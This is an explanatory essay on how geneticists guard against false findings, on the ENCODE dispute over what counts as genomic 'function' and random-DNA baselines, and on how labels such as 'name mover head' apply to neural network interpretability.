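Suppose a disease is more common in the north of a country because of the climate, and a harmless variant has a frequency of 60% in the north and 40% in the south. If 70% of the patients in a study come from the north, but only half of the healthy controls do, the variant's frequency will be 54% among patients and 50% among controls. The odds ratio would be about 1.17, well above the 1.044 of a real depression variant. With 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls, the p-value would be around 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which passes the genome-wide threshold. A larger sample would make the false result look stronger, and a second study that recruited in the same way would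 replicate it.

The usual correction uses principal components, which summarise the main ways people's DNA varies across the sample and often track geography. Researchers include them in the statistical model so that, in effect, they compare patients with controls of similar ancestry. In its core European samples, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium used the first four components by default, plus any of the next 16 that differed between patients and controls. Another approach is to compare siblings, who have the same ancestry.

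### Flexible analysis

Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. Both Culverhouse and colleagues and Border and colleagues used it. The 2007 working group wanted a similar limit. Researchers could apply a looser threshold to variants they had good reason to suspect, but only if they declared this before the analysis began.

Journals could also refuse weak studies. *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies* (Hewitt, 2011) set out rules for the journal *Behavior Genetics*, which published them in its first issue of 2012. A candidate-gene paper usually had to be a well-powered direct replication, a new finding with such a replication in the same paper, or a meta-analysis. A new finding without a replication had to come from an adequately powered study and reach genome-wide significance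 after correction for every trait, environment and subgroup tested. The 2003 Dunedin paper would not have met these rules. The rules did not favor positive results over negative ones in well-run replications. Lahey and Matthys adapted them for the *Journal of Abnormal Child Psychology* in *Editorial Policy*.

Sharing summary data makes selective reporting harder. Geneticists often release the estimated effect and p-value for every variant they tested, most of which showed no association. Anyone with a theory about a particular variant can then look up its result. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium posted its depression results in this form, but researchers must apply for access to individual records and to data from the testing company 23andMe.

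### From association to cause

A replicated association shows that something in a region of the genome is correlated with a trait. It doesn't identify the variant responsible, the gene that variant acts on, or what that gene does. The 2007 working group called replication "only the beginning" of the search for the cause.

The depression study shows how much work remains. The consortium used fine-mapping, which statistically compares correlated neighbouring variants to estimate how likely each one is to be causal. Only 24 variants had an estimated probability above 95%. At 224 regions, the researchers narrowed the list to ten or fewer candidates. They also looked for variants that affect both depression and the activity of a nearby gene. Their strictest methods produced 308 high-confidence gene associations, but only 15 genes had support from more than one kind of evidence. The researchers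 suggest that the methods may be sensitive to different kinds of variant, but the limited overlap makes it hard to be confident about any single gene.

Most variants that GWAS detect lie in or near regulatory DNA, which controls when and where cells use genes. Sinnott-Armstrong, Fields and colleagues explain in *Understanding genetic variants in context* that one regulatory element can activate several genes, and that researchers often don't know which type of cell to study. Laboratories can now make every possible single-letter change in a gene and measure how each affects cells. Researchers have used such results to reinterpret about 70% of the variants of uncertain significance in the cancer gene TP53, but only about 15% of those in PTEN, another cancer gene. These experiments mostly measure simple things such as cell growth, rather than complex conditions such as depression.

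Overreading is especially dangerous in the diagnosis of rare diseases, where doctors may act on a single variant in a single patient. MacArthur and Gunter (2014) warn in *Guidelines for Finding Genetic Variants Underlying Human Disease* that sequencing anyone's genome reveals hundreds of "interesting-looking" variants, and that it is easy to build a causal story around one of them. A false story can lead to unnecessary treatment or the termination of a pregnancy.

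In *Guidelines for investigating causality of sequence variants in human disease*, MacArthur, Manolio and colleagues (2014) proposed rules for calling a variant causal. The rules call for evidence about both the gene and the particular variant. A variant may damage a protein without causing the patient's disease, because the disease may have nothing to do with that protein. *DNA Sequence Analysis in Clinical Medicine, Proceeding Cautiously* stresses the guidelines' point that predicting a variant is damaging does not prove that it causes disease.

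*The CACNA1B R1389H variant is not associated with myoclonus-dystonia* describes a typical case. Researchers had attributed a movement disorder in one family to a variant that the affected relatives carried. But two other rare variants matched the pattern of the disorder in that family just as perfectly, and the first variant was not associated with the disorder in a large European sample.

The guidelines have not been easy to meet. *Whole-Exome Sequencing for the Identification of Genetic Factors* (2026) used them to assess sequencing studies of severe bacterial infections, and none met all the criteria the reviewers selected.

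### Which changes mattered most?

Geneticists adopted many of these changes at around the same time, so it's hard to separate their effects. But simple arithmetic strongly suggests that the stricter significance threshold did the most to reduce false positives. If one variant in 10,000 matters, about 99.8% of the findings from a study with a threshold of 0.05 would be false, even with perfect power. With a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, about 99.5% would be true, even with only 10% power.

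Early results support the same conclusion. In 2008, when samples were much smaller than today's, Dudbridge and Gusnanto knew of no association that had passed that threshold and later proved false. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which ran one of the first large GWAS, used a threshold ten times looser and also had few false positives. However, it followed up only regions where several neighbouring variants showed a signal, which would have removed many errors in reading the DNA.

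Larger samples account for most of the growth in the number of findings. The journal policies probably contributed less, since they came about six years after the first GWAS.

### What the safeguards missed

The threshold protects claims about single variants much better than claims that combine thousands of variants, most of which don't meet it.

From 2012, a series of papers reported that variants for greater height were more common in northern than in southern Europe, and that the difference was too large to result from random drift. Natural selection seemed to explain it. Most of these papers took their effect sizes from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies with 253,288 people. Researchers knew that ancestry could bias the estimates, so some of them checked the result in about 17,500 pairs of siblings and found the same pattern.

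In 2019 two groups repeated the analysis with data from UK Biobank, whose participants have much more similar ancestry. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (*Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*) did not find the north–south gradient in any of four versions of the data. Sohail, Maier and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier papers, compared scores that included variants that did not reach genome-wide significance (*Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*). The p-value for differences between European populations was 10⁻²²⁰ with effect sizes from GIANT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ with effect sizes from UK Biobank. With estimates from UK Biobank siblings, the signal disappeared.

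The problem was incomplete correction for ancestry. Variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have more positive estimated effects on height in GIANT than in UK Biobank. Each study in GIANT had corrected for ancestry separately, and Sohail and colleagues suspect that some were too small to do it well. So pooling the studies, which gave GIANT its statistical power, may also have introduced the bias. The sibling data should have been free of this bias, but a software bug had left the released estimates uncorrected. The researchers who produced them confirmed the bug in November 2018, and the corrected data showed no consistent signal of selection.

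The bias at any one variant was small, but a score adds up the effects of many variants, so biases in the same direction accumulate while random errors partly cancel. Both groups used scores with about 1,700 variants. If each variant had a bias only a tenth as large as its typical random error, the total bias would be about four times as large as the total random error.

Neither group doubted the individual associations. Berg and colleagues found that the effect sizes in GIANT and UK Biobank were highly correlated (r² = 0.78 for the leading variants). Sohail and colleagues found a small sign of selection within Britain when they used only genome-wide significant variants, but they were cautious about it because some bias could remain even in UK Biobank.

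Polygenic scores also transfer poorly between populations. A GWAS often detects a variant that people tend to inherit along with the causal one, and these inheritance patterns differ between populations. The effect of a particular variant can also differ. *The Genetic Architecture of Depression in Individuals of East Asian Ancestry* reported a variant associated with depression in East Asian samples, while European data ruled out an effect of similar size.

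The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium tested how well a simpler type of score transferred between ancestries. The score explained 3.9% of the variation in liability to depression among people of European ancestry, but had no detectable association with depression in the largest sample of people with African ancestry. Adding the study's more diverse participants to the data used to build the score made no significant difference for any group, perhaps because there were still too few people of each ancestry.

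## What did the ENCODE project mean by "function", and why was it disputed?

The safeguards geneticists adopted for association studies protect against false findings. The dispute over ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, was instead about what to call measurements that nearly everyone accepted. The project began in 2003 and aims to find every functional element in the human genome. In September 2012 its members published 30 papers at once, and the main one assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. Many journalists took this to mean that "junk DNA", DNA that does nothing useful for the organism, was not junk after all.

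### What ENCODE measured

National Geographic's *ENCODE* reports that 442 scientists ran 24 types of experiment on 147 types of cell. Some experiments looked for transcription, in which a cell copies DNA into RNA. Others looked for places where proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA and help control which genes the cell transcribes. Still others examined chromatin, the combination of DNA and the proteins it winds around, called histones. Chemical marks on histones tend to differ between active and inactive regions, and other proteins can reach loosely packed, or "open", chromatin more easily.

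The main paper, *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), defines a functional element as a stretch of DNA that either encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". To decide which signals to keep, the researchers measured how well repeated experiments agreed. They found that 80.4% of the genome took part in at least one event involving RNA or chromatin, in at least one cell type.

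A total defined by "at least one" can only grow as researchers add experiments and cell types. For example, the sites most exposed to a DNA-cutting enzyme covered an average of 1.0% of the genome in each of ENCODE's main cell types, but 3.9% when the researchers combined those cell types. The total depends even more on which signals count:

| Signal | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any ENCODE signal | 80.4% |
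| RNA | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Any signal except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Open chromatin | 15.2% |
| Known binding sequences or "footprints" left by bound proteins | 8.5% |
| Exons of protein-coding genes | 2.9% |

Exons are the parts of a gene that stay in the finished RNA, and introns are the parts that the cell transcribes and then cuts out. Most of the RNA in the second row came from introns or from other DNA near genes. Birney (2012), who coordinated ENCODE's analysis, wrote in a blog post on the day of publication that about 60% of the genome was already known to be exon or intron. Since several of the experiments detect anything a cell transcribes, only the other 20 percentage points were unexpected. In *ENCODE Decodes the genome… but how much is functional?* (2012), the geneticist Mike White called being an intron "a pretty low bar to meet" for function.

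### From "active" to "not junk"

The claim became stronger in stages, without any new findings. The researchers observed that most of the genome takes part in some biochemical event. They defined any reproducible event as a sign of a functional element, and in the abstract they described the result as "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome".

The word "biochemical" still limited the claim, but news reports often left it out. The journal *Science* ran a headline saying that ENCODE had written a "eulogy for junk DNA". A journalist at the Boston radio station WBUR (2012) summarised the news as the discovery that junk DNA was full of important gene switches, and admitted to having thought that people already knew this.

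*The Case for Junk DNA*, by Palazzo and Gregory (2014), points out that biologists had known for decades that some DNA outside protein-coding genes has important functions. "Noncoding" never meant "junk", so finding more switches in noncoding DNA doesn't show that the rest of it is useful. The switches also made up only a small part of the 80% of the genome to which ENCODE assigned a function. Birney explained that the "4 million switches" in the publicity were the binding sequences and footprints, which cover about 8.5% of the genome.

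Birney's post is written as an interview with an imaginary sceptic, who asks why the abstract and press release emphasised 80% when 10% to 20% was easier to defend. Birney had originally wanted to give two figures, 80% overall and a "conservative floor" of 20%, but most readers would not have had the patience for an explanation of why they were so far apart. The consortium chose 80% because it included every experiment and best conveyed the difference between a genome of "dead wood" and one "alive with activity". Birney added that the bigger number "brings home the impact of this work to a much wider audience".

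Birney also insisted that the figure was accurate as a statement about specific biochemical activity. That seems right, but whether DNA is dead wood depends on what the activity does for the organism, which most of the experiments did not test. The true figure could be lower than even the 20% floor if some binding has no consequences. The researchers reached that floor by doubling the 8.5%, because they estimated that they had found about half of the binding sites, and then adding the exons.

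Timmer (2012), in *Most of What you Read was Wrong*, put much of the blame on the press releases. Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped plan ENCODE, considered the project a success but objected in *The ENCODE project* (2013) to a misleading "all the textbooks are wrong" story. A commenter on Birney's post complained of already having to argue with an opponent of evolution who was citing the 80%.

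### Two accounts of function

The distinction between causal-role and selected-effect functions comes from philosophers, who had been arguing about the word "function" since the 1970s. On the causal-role account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is what it does that helps explain something the whole system can do. Pumping is a function of the heart when we explain how blood circulates, and so is making sounds when we explain how a doctor can detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope.

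The selected-effect account goes back to Larry Wright, who argued in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later developed this idea in terms of natural selection. On their account the heart's sound isn't a function, however useful it may be to doctors. The account also explains malfunction easily. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on its history and not on what it can do now. (How to apply either account to a neural network, which has a training history but no ancestors, is a separate problem.)

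Scientific American's *ENCODE, Apple Maps and function* describes ENCODE's functions as causal rather than selected. Even the causal label is generous, because Cummins's account requires a capacity that the part helps to explain, and a protein that sticks to a piece of DNA may not help to explain anything. *Multiplex enhancer-reporter assays uncover unsophisticated TP53 enhancer logic* (2016) reports a test of 859 sites in the genome where p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, binds. Only 350 of them, or 41%, clearly increased the activity of a test gene when p53 was present, compared with about 1% of the negative controls. Binding was therefore good evidence of a regulatory role, but most of the bound sites did not show one in this test.

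The main objection to causal-role functions is that they are too easy to find. In a scathing 2013 paper, Dan Graur and colleagues asked why it should matter that cells transcribe 74.7% of the genome, when they replicate 100% of it and replication is also a reproducible biochemical event. Birney had tried to exclude such cases by requiring a "specific" activity, so that the chemical bonds joining the letters of all DNA would not count. But the published definition includes no threshold for specificity, and transcription of most of the genome is not very specific.

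Selected effects, by contrast, are hard to establish because researchers have to infer what selection did in the past, and they may exclude things that matter to medicine. Birney mentions the shape of the nose, which DNA affects but selection may not act on. The APOE variant ε4 mostly causes illness after the age at which people have children, so selection may act on that effect only weakly. A mutation can also turn useless DNA into a switch that activates a cancer gene, which a doctor would want to know about even though the original DNA had no selected function.

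Whether DNA has a function also depends on whose survival counts. About half of the human genome comes from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places, or did so in the past. In *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017), Doolittle and Brunet argue that such elements have selected functions, "but for themselves, not for us". An element may carry working genes and be transcribed because transcription helped it spread. Transcription would then be a selected effect, even with no benefit to the person carrying the element.

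### Critics and defenders

Graur and Ford Doolittle both wanted to reserve "function" for selected effects, at least in arguments about junk DNA. Doolittle thought the mistake went beyond ENCODE. In *The Philosophical Approach*, an interview with Gitschier, he said that many molecular biologists believe every letter of DNA is there for a reason, as if natural selection had taken over from a God who doesn't make junk.

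Manolis Kellis and other ENCODE researchers replied in 2014 that there are three kinds of evidence for function. Biochemical evidence shows activity, evolutionary evidence shows that selection has preserved a sequence, and genetic evidence shows what happens when someone alters it. Each has limits. A biochemical signal may have no consequences, recently evolved elements may leave little trace in comparisons between species, and a genetic experiment may find no effect because another element compensates. Kellis and colleagues therefore treated the three as complementary. That approach is sensible, but it doesn't support the 80% figure, which came from biochemical evidence alone.

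The philosophers Pierre-Luc Germain, Emanuele Ratti and Federico Boem made a stronger defence in the same year. They argued that selection is only a proxy for the causal roles that researchers care about, and perhaps a poor one in medicine. They read ENCODE as claiming that 80% of the genome engages in relevant biochemical activity and very probably has a causal role in something of biomedical interest.

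ENCODE's comparison with genome-wide association studies supports part of this. Of the disease-associated and trait-associated variants examined, 34% fell in sites of open chromatin, compared with about 23% of variants in general. For regions bound by transcription factors, the figures were 12% and 6%. ENCODE's maps can therefore help researchers guess which variant in an associated region is responsible. But this evidence concerns the narrower signals, and most of the 80% comes from RNA and broad histone marks, so it is weak support for the claim that four fifths of the genome probably has a biomedical role.

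ENCODE's later publications are more careful. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) still counts sequences that specify products such as proteins as functional, but now requires biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from the same year, describes nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in humans, covering about 8% of the genome, that "may serve functional roles".

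### How much does selection preserve?

Mutations occur throughout the genome. They accumulate over millions of years where the sequence doesn't matter, but people and animals with harmful mutations in important sequences leave fewer descendants. Important sequences therefore differ less between species, which biologists call evolutionary constraint.

The 2012 ENCODE paper cites estimates that 3% to 8% of the genome is under constraint, and notes that some other analyses had suggested much more. Rands and colleagues estimated 8.2% in 2014. Christmas and colleagues compared 240 mammal species in 2023 and estimated at least 10.7%. ENCODE's 80% figure is seven to ten times the 2014 and 2023 estimates.

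ENCODE's candidate elements cover about as much of the genome as Rands and colleagues' estimate, but not the same DNA. Christmas and colleagues identified 101 million individual letters as constrained, and half of these had no functional annotation in ENCODE's resource. This supports Kellis and colleagues' point that each kind of evidence is incomplete.

Estimates of constraint may be too low. Birney noted that the often-quoted figure of 5% came from comparing humans and mice in windows of 50 letters, and that comparisons across mammals miss DNA that became useful only recently. ENCODE found some evidence of such DNA in sequences that only primates have, where variants inside ENCODE's regions tended to be rarer than those outside. This suggests that selection has been removing some variants from those regions. The researchers concluded that some of this DNA matters, but they couldn't easily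 measure how much with this method. Birney favoured an estimate of 10% to 15% for the whole genome, though he acknowledged that others disputed the method behind it.

In *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, Mattick and Dinger (2013) went further and called the argument from constraint circular. To decide whether a sequence has changed unusually slowly, researchers compare it with DNA assumed to do nothing, often old transposable elements. If some of those elements are useful, they have changed more slowly than useless DNA would, and the estimate of constraint is too low. Mattick and Dinger also argued that regulatory DNA can change a lot without losing its function. Both points are reasonable, but they would have to raise the estimate of functional DNA eightfold to bring it from 10% to 80%.

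Another argument against so high a figure is based on mutation rates rather than comparisons between species. Scientific American's *Friction over Function* reports that, according to mathematical models of evolution, at least 85% to 90% of the genome cannot be critical to human health, because otherwise harmful mutations would have wiped people out. A rough version of the calculation starts with the 70 or so new mutations each child is born with. If 80% of the genome mattered, and a tenth of the mutations there were harmful, each child would have an average of *U* = 5.6 new harmful mutations. In the simplest model, where harmful mutations act independently, a couple would then need about 2*e*ᵁ children, or about 540, to keep the population steady. If 8% of the genome mattered, *U* would be 0.56 and the couple would need 3.5 children.

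The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and selection may remove mutations more efficiently than this model assumes. The argument also applies only to DNA whose exact sequence matters, since a stretch that just keeps two genes the right distance apart could mutate freely. Even so, 540 is so far from what people could manage that the conclusion doesn't depend on the details.

Critics also point to differences in genome size between species. A commenter under Birney's post asked why various onions, ferns and salamanders need genomes 5 to 80 times the size of a human's, while pufferfish manage with far less DNA than humans have. Mattick and Dinger reply that some organisms with unusually large genomes have extra copies of whole sets of chromosomes. That explains some of the large genomes, but not why pufferfish can live with so little DNA.

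### What would random DNA do?

Neither account of function includes an estimate of how much biochemical activity to expect from DNA that has no function. White raised this problem in *ENCODE Media FAIL (or, Where's the Null Hypothesis?)* (2012) and argued that such DNA would still show some. Transcription factors bind to short sequences, which turn up by chance. A particular sequence of eight letters should occur about once in every 65,536 (4⁸) letters, or roughly 40,000 times along one strand of the mouse genome. A factor that can also bind to a few variations of its sequence has many more places to bind.

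In 2013 Eddy proposed what became known as the Random Genome Project. Researchers would put millions of letters of random DNA into a cell and measure that DNA's activity the way ENCODE had measured the real genome's. This would give a baseline, much as a language model with random weights does for interpretability methods.

Just as a significant result multiplies the odds that an effect is real by power divided by threshold, biochemical activity multiplies the odds that a piece of DNA is functional by

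share of functional DNA that shows the activity / share of nonfunctional DNA that shows it

Researchers can use experiments on random DNA to estimate how often DNA without a function shows a given biochemical activity. If it nearly always does, the activity is very weak evidence of function, however reliably they can reproduce it.

#### Short sequences in the mouse retina

White's laboratory carried out a small version of this test in 2013 with Crx, a transcription factor involved in eye development. Variations of the eight-letter sequence that Crx recognizes occur more than 6.6 million times in the mouse genome, but Crx binds to only about 14,000 of them. White wanted to know whether the packing of the chromatin hides most of the sites or something in the nearby sequence distinguishes the ones that Crx binds.

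The team cut the sites out of their surroundings as 84-letter pieces of DNA and put them on small rings of DNA, where they would all be packed the same way. They then measured how strongly each piece activated a test gene in the retinas of newborn mice. According to *Massively parallel in vivo enhancer assay* (2013), they compared 1,300 bound sequences with 3,000 controls, including random DNA and sequences with equally good recognition sites that Crx does not bind in the genome.

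*Finding function in the genome part 2* (2013) reports that the bound sequences differed clearly from random DNA even outside their normal surroundings, while the unbound ones behaved much like random DNA. White had expected packing to explain the difference, but the information that separates the two groups must lie largely within those 84 letters. The team couldn't find an obvious pattern in them.

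White wrote that without the random sequences, the unbound DNA would have "looked very functional", only somewhat less so than the bound DNA. In *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis*, White (2013) concluded more broadly that most DNA will look functional at the biochemical level. The experiment supports this for one kind of activity in one tissue. It also shows that binding by Crx, unlike the presence of a recognition site alone, is real evidence of a regulatory role.

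#### A gene written backwards

Longer sequences required better methods of making DNA. Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, built a reversed copy of about 100,000 letters of human DNA around the gene *HPRT1*. Reversal destroys the gene and the switches that evolved with it, but keeps the overall composition and pattern of repeats. They put the reversed and normal versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

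In yeast, both versions had about three times as many starting points for transcription per 100,000 letters as the yeast genome itself. At eight of these points, four in each version, the researchers placed a gene that yeast needs to grow without the nutrient histidine, and the gene worked at all eight. Yeast also transcribed foreign DNA readily in other experiments, including one in which it transcribed more than 99% of the letters. With a baseline that high, finding that yeast transcribes a sequence multiplies the odds that the sequence has a function by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

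In the mouse cells, the normal human gene worked but the reversed sequence was silent. The RNA measurements picked up between zero and four fragments from it, fewer than the 10 to 30 typical of equally long gene-free stretches of the mouse genome. This counted against the assumption that mammalian cells transcribe random DNA as freely as yeast does. Camellato and colleagues suggested that much of the faint transcription seen across the genome may be measurement error, but that stronger transcription may well be functional.

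The chromatin results were less favourable to ENCODE's definition. Parts of the reversed sequence acquired H3K27me3, a histone mark that ENCODE measured and that is associated with inactive DNA. The pattern was almost identical when the researchers inserted the sequence into a different chromosome. A sequence that had never evolved to do anything therefore had a reproducible biochemical signature, and it would seem to count as a functional element by the 2012 definition.

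The reversal probably caused the excess of the mark by creating more CG pairs. In mammalian DNA, the letter C is rarely followed by G, but G is followed by C more often, so writing the sequence backwards nearly quadrupled the number of CG pairs. The researchers built another version with no CG pairs. It no longer had the excess of the mark, but the cells still didn't transcribe it, so the mark was not what had prevented transcription.

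This result came from one sequence in one type of cell. Eddy, who discussed the new experiments in *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes* (2024), has argued that 100,000 letters are too few to set a baseline, because transcription is patchy at that scale even in the normal human genome and a random sequence could be silent by chance.

#### A whole genome, by prediction

*Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* (Adey, Maddock and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the problem of scale by using a computer model instead of cells. The model, Puffin-D, was trained on human data to predict where transcription starts. Adey and colleagues ran it on the entire human genome and on several scrambled versions, including one that was reversed. It predicted about 2.26 million starting points in the real genome, close to the 2.22 million in an experimental dataset,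 and about 520,000 in the reversed genome. By this estimate, background noise accounts for at most a quarter of the places where human transcription starts.

The answer depends heavily on how the DNA is scrambled. When the researchers shuffled it within short windows and preserved the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs, the model predicted about 440,000 starting points. When they shuffled individual letters over long distances, it predicted 101. Which baseline is right depends on why the genome has its local composition. If selection shaped that composition, preserving it builds some of the function into the control. If it comes from biases in how mutations arise, destroying it sets the baseline too low and makes ordinary DNA look special.

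The predictions may also be wrong. The researchers checked the model against Camellato and colleagues' reversed sequences and found that it correctly predicted no transcription. But a model that missed most transcription starting points in unfamiliar DNA would also have passed that test. The researchers also contrast their results with a 2024 study by Luthra and colleagues, which used another model and predicted similar chromatin patterns in real and random human DNA. Both results can be right, since chromatin marks may be common in random DNA even if transcription is not. In that case, transcription would be better evidence of function than the broad histone marks that contributed so much to the 80%.

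Transcription above the background level needn't be useful. Transposable elements don't seem to cause the excess, because repeats make up 40% of the genome but contain only 6% to 10% of the starting points. Adey and colleagues think that some of the RNA may have undiscovered functions, or that the act of transcription may help the cell, for example by pushing other proteins off the DNA. But they also suggest that mutation alone, without selection, may produce starting points more often than random shuffling does. They call for experiments with random DNA in human cells, which would test the model's baseline but wouldn't decide between selection and mutation.

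## What does it mean to say that part of a network has a function?

The dispute over ENCODE was about the meaning of "function", and labels for parts of neural networks raise the same problem. For example, Wang and colleagues gave the label "name mover" to three heads that copy the correct name to the output in IOI sentences. A reader could interpret that label as at least six different claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

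| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The head responds to names | Its attention is higher for names than for other words, across many kinds of text |
| The name is readable from its output | A simple classifier, or probe, can predict the name from the head's activation in new sentences |
| The network does the task worse without it | Ablating the head damages this task more than other tasks |
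| Restoring it repairs the damage | Putting the original activation back after an ablation brings back the right answer |
| Its state carries over to a new prompt | Copying its activation into a different prompt changes the answer as predicted, and by more than control activations do |
| Training favoured it for this effect | The training history shows that moving names reduced errors while the head was forming |

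Only the claim about training concerns a selected effect, while the claims about ablation, repair and transfer concern causal roles. Even if a head responds to names, or a probe can read names from it, the head may have no role in the task, because the rest of the network may not use that information.

Most interpretability researchers are looking for causal roles. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) describe the aim as uncovering a network's "functional organisation", meaning the organised activities of the components that matter to what the network does. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Sticking a label that reads "phone" on an apple can make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Researchers could explain this once they found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its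 written name.

That explanation doesn't require training history, but deciding whether the neurons malfunction when they respond to the label does. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so reading words in images may well have helped it during training. If so, the neurons were doing what training favoured, even though CLIP's answer was wrong.

*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a page on Mechanistic Validity, a website that proposes standards for the field, distinguishes belonging to a circuit from having a role in it. Ablation can show that a head belongs to the IOI circuit. To call the head a name mover, researchers should also show that its weights suit it to copying names, that it doesn't behave the same way on inputs where the label wouldn't apply, and that the label leads to predictions they can test independently. Another page on the site asks for an explicit rule stating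 which measurable conditions make a head a name mover.

Wang and colleagues' test of the weights could supply part of such a rule, since their name movers copied names far more reliably than the average head. The test covers only what a head does with a name it attends to, so a full rule would also have to specify when the head attends to names.

### Does a head's state work in a new prompt?

Researchers often support a claim about a component by showing that ablating it damages a behaviour, that a probe can read relevant information from it, and that restoring it repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether attention heads that meet all three conditions can also transfer a computation to a different prompt.

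The experiments used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small for late 2026. The tasks fell into five families: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. To find candidate heads for each family, Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell, then subtracted the largest fall in any other family. This gave a set of up to five heads for each model and family. Probes could identify the task family from the sets' activations with 76% to 93% accuracy.

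For the transfer test, Quirke took a head's activation from a source prompt that asked for one operation and copied it into a matched target prompt that asked for another. If the head's state carries an instruction to add, then copying it into a subtraction prompt should move the model towards the source prompt's answer. But that answer might become more likely because the activation carries other information from the source prompt. Quirke repeated the test with sources that asked for the same operation as the target, sources that had the same answer but a different operation, and random changes of matched size. A head passed only if copying its activation had a larger effect than these controls and changed which answer the model ranked first. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, including every model and every family at least once.

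Clock times in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, equivalent to cutting the answer's probability to about 15% of its original value. No other family lost more than 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. So the head seemed to act while the model was processing the question.

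Copying that head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209, multiplying its probability by about 3.4. This doesn't show that the head transferred addition, because the increase was larger, 1.338 (a factor of about 3.8), in a control where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target. Other candidate answers also became more probable, including ones that only had the right format. Quirke concludes that the head moved broad information about the prompt and not the operation itself. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the head is in the network's first layer, where it can only combine information from the raw tokens.

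None of the other examples passed either. Quirke lists six individual heads and two sets of five heads where restoration at the prompt's tokens repaired at least 70% of the damage. In some of these, transfer moved the scores no more than the controls did, and in others it did almost nothing or lowered the score of the source answer. For one Llama head in the digits family, restoration repaired all of the damage, but transfer changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001.

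A failed transfer doesn't prove that a component lacks the state, because the method may be unable to move it. Quirke checked this in two settings where a movable state was known to exist. The first used a known "function vector" in Qwen, which is a direction that represents a task. Adding it raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt didn't specify the task, but the success rate was zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a tiny network that Quirke trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the instruction, with a success rate of 0.94 compared with 0.33 for the best random control. But only one of three training runs produced a network with a state strong enough to test.

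The main experiment tried to use attention heads in a full-sized model to override an explicit instruction, and neither check did this. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that these models lack a portable state. Other components, or several heads together, might carry one. The main transfer results also lack complete error estimates, and each task family had only 25 prompts.

In an extension to compound sums in Qwen, a probe could easily tell whether a prompt of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c* called for addition or subtraction inside the brackets. Quirke added the corresponding direction to the network's activations, but the model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 trials in either direction. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

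Even a definite failure to transfer would not show that a head has no function. A head might help the network keep track of the times in a question without carrying an instruction to add them, and that would still be a causal role. But the experiment does show that we can't infer from ablation, probing and repair that a head carries a state that does the same job elsewhere. A label such as "addition head" can lead readers to make that inference.

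### Can training give a component a function?

Selected-effect functions depend on history. A trained network has a history, but whether it is the right kind depends on how broadly we define selection.

Some philosophers think that processes other than biological reproduction can also give parts functions. On Justin Garson's account, a part's function can be whatever it did that led to its being kept over others in a population. He means this to cover the brain, where some connections between nerve cells survive at the expense of others because of what they do. Nicholas Shea holds that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can give a system functions.

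Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, fits the idea of learning from feedback well. It reduces the loss, a measure of the network's prediction error, in many small steps. At each step *t*, it calculates how the loss would change with each weight, a slope *gₜ*, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In the simplest version, with a step size η, the final value of a weight is

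final weight = initial weight − η × (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *g_T*)

The initial weight is random. Everything else in the formula records how small changes to that weight would have affected the loss. This comes close to Wright's requirement that a thing's effects explain why it is there.

On the other hand, natural selection works on variants that reproduce at different rates, while gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. It calculates an improvement and makes it directly, rather than creating many versions of a head and keeping the best one. If functions require a history of reproduction, as in the biological versions of the selected-effect account, heads don't have them. Engineers' intentions may give the whole network a function, but nobody intended GPT-2 to have a name mover head.

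Garson's account is harder to apply. It requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, so hard pebbles on a beach don't acquire a function by outlasting soft ones. The heads of a network affect one another in a similar way. Once one head has reduced a particular error, the gradient pushes the others less strongly towards reducing it. Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at every step, so a useful pattern persists only if the gradient keeps renewing it. But this is still continuous adjustment, which can only loosely be described as retaining some heads over others.

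Shea's account seems to fit best. We can reasonably say that training can confer functions in this broader sense, but the formula doesn't justify naming them after whatever a component visibly does, because each slope combines a weight's effects on many pieces of text. Copying names might explain much or very little of how training shaped a head, and ablating the finished head cannot show how much.

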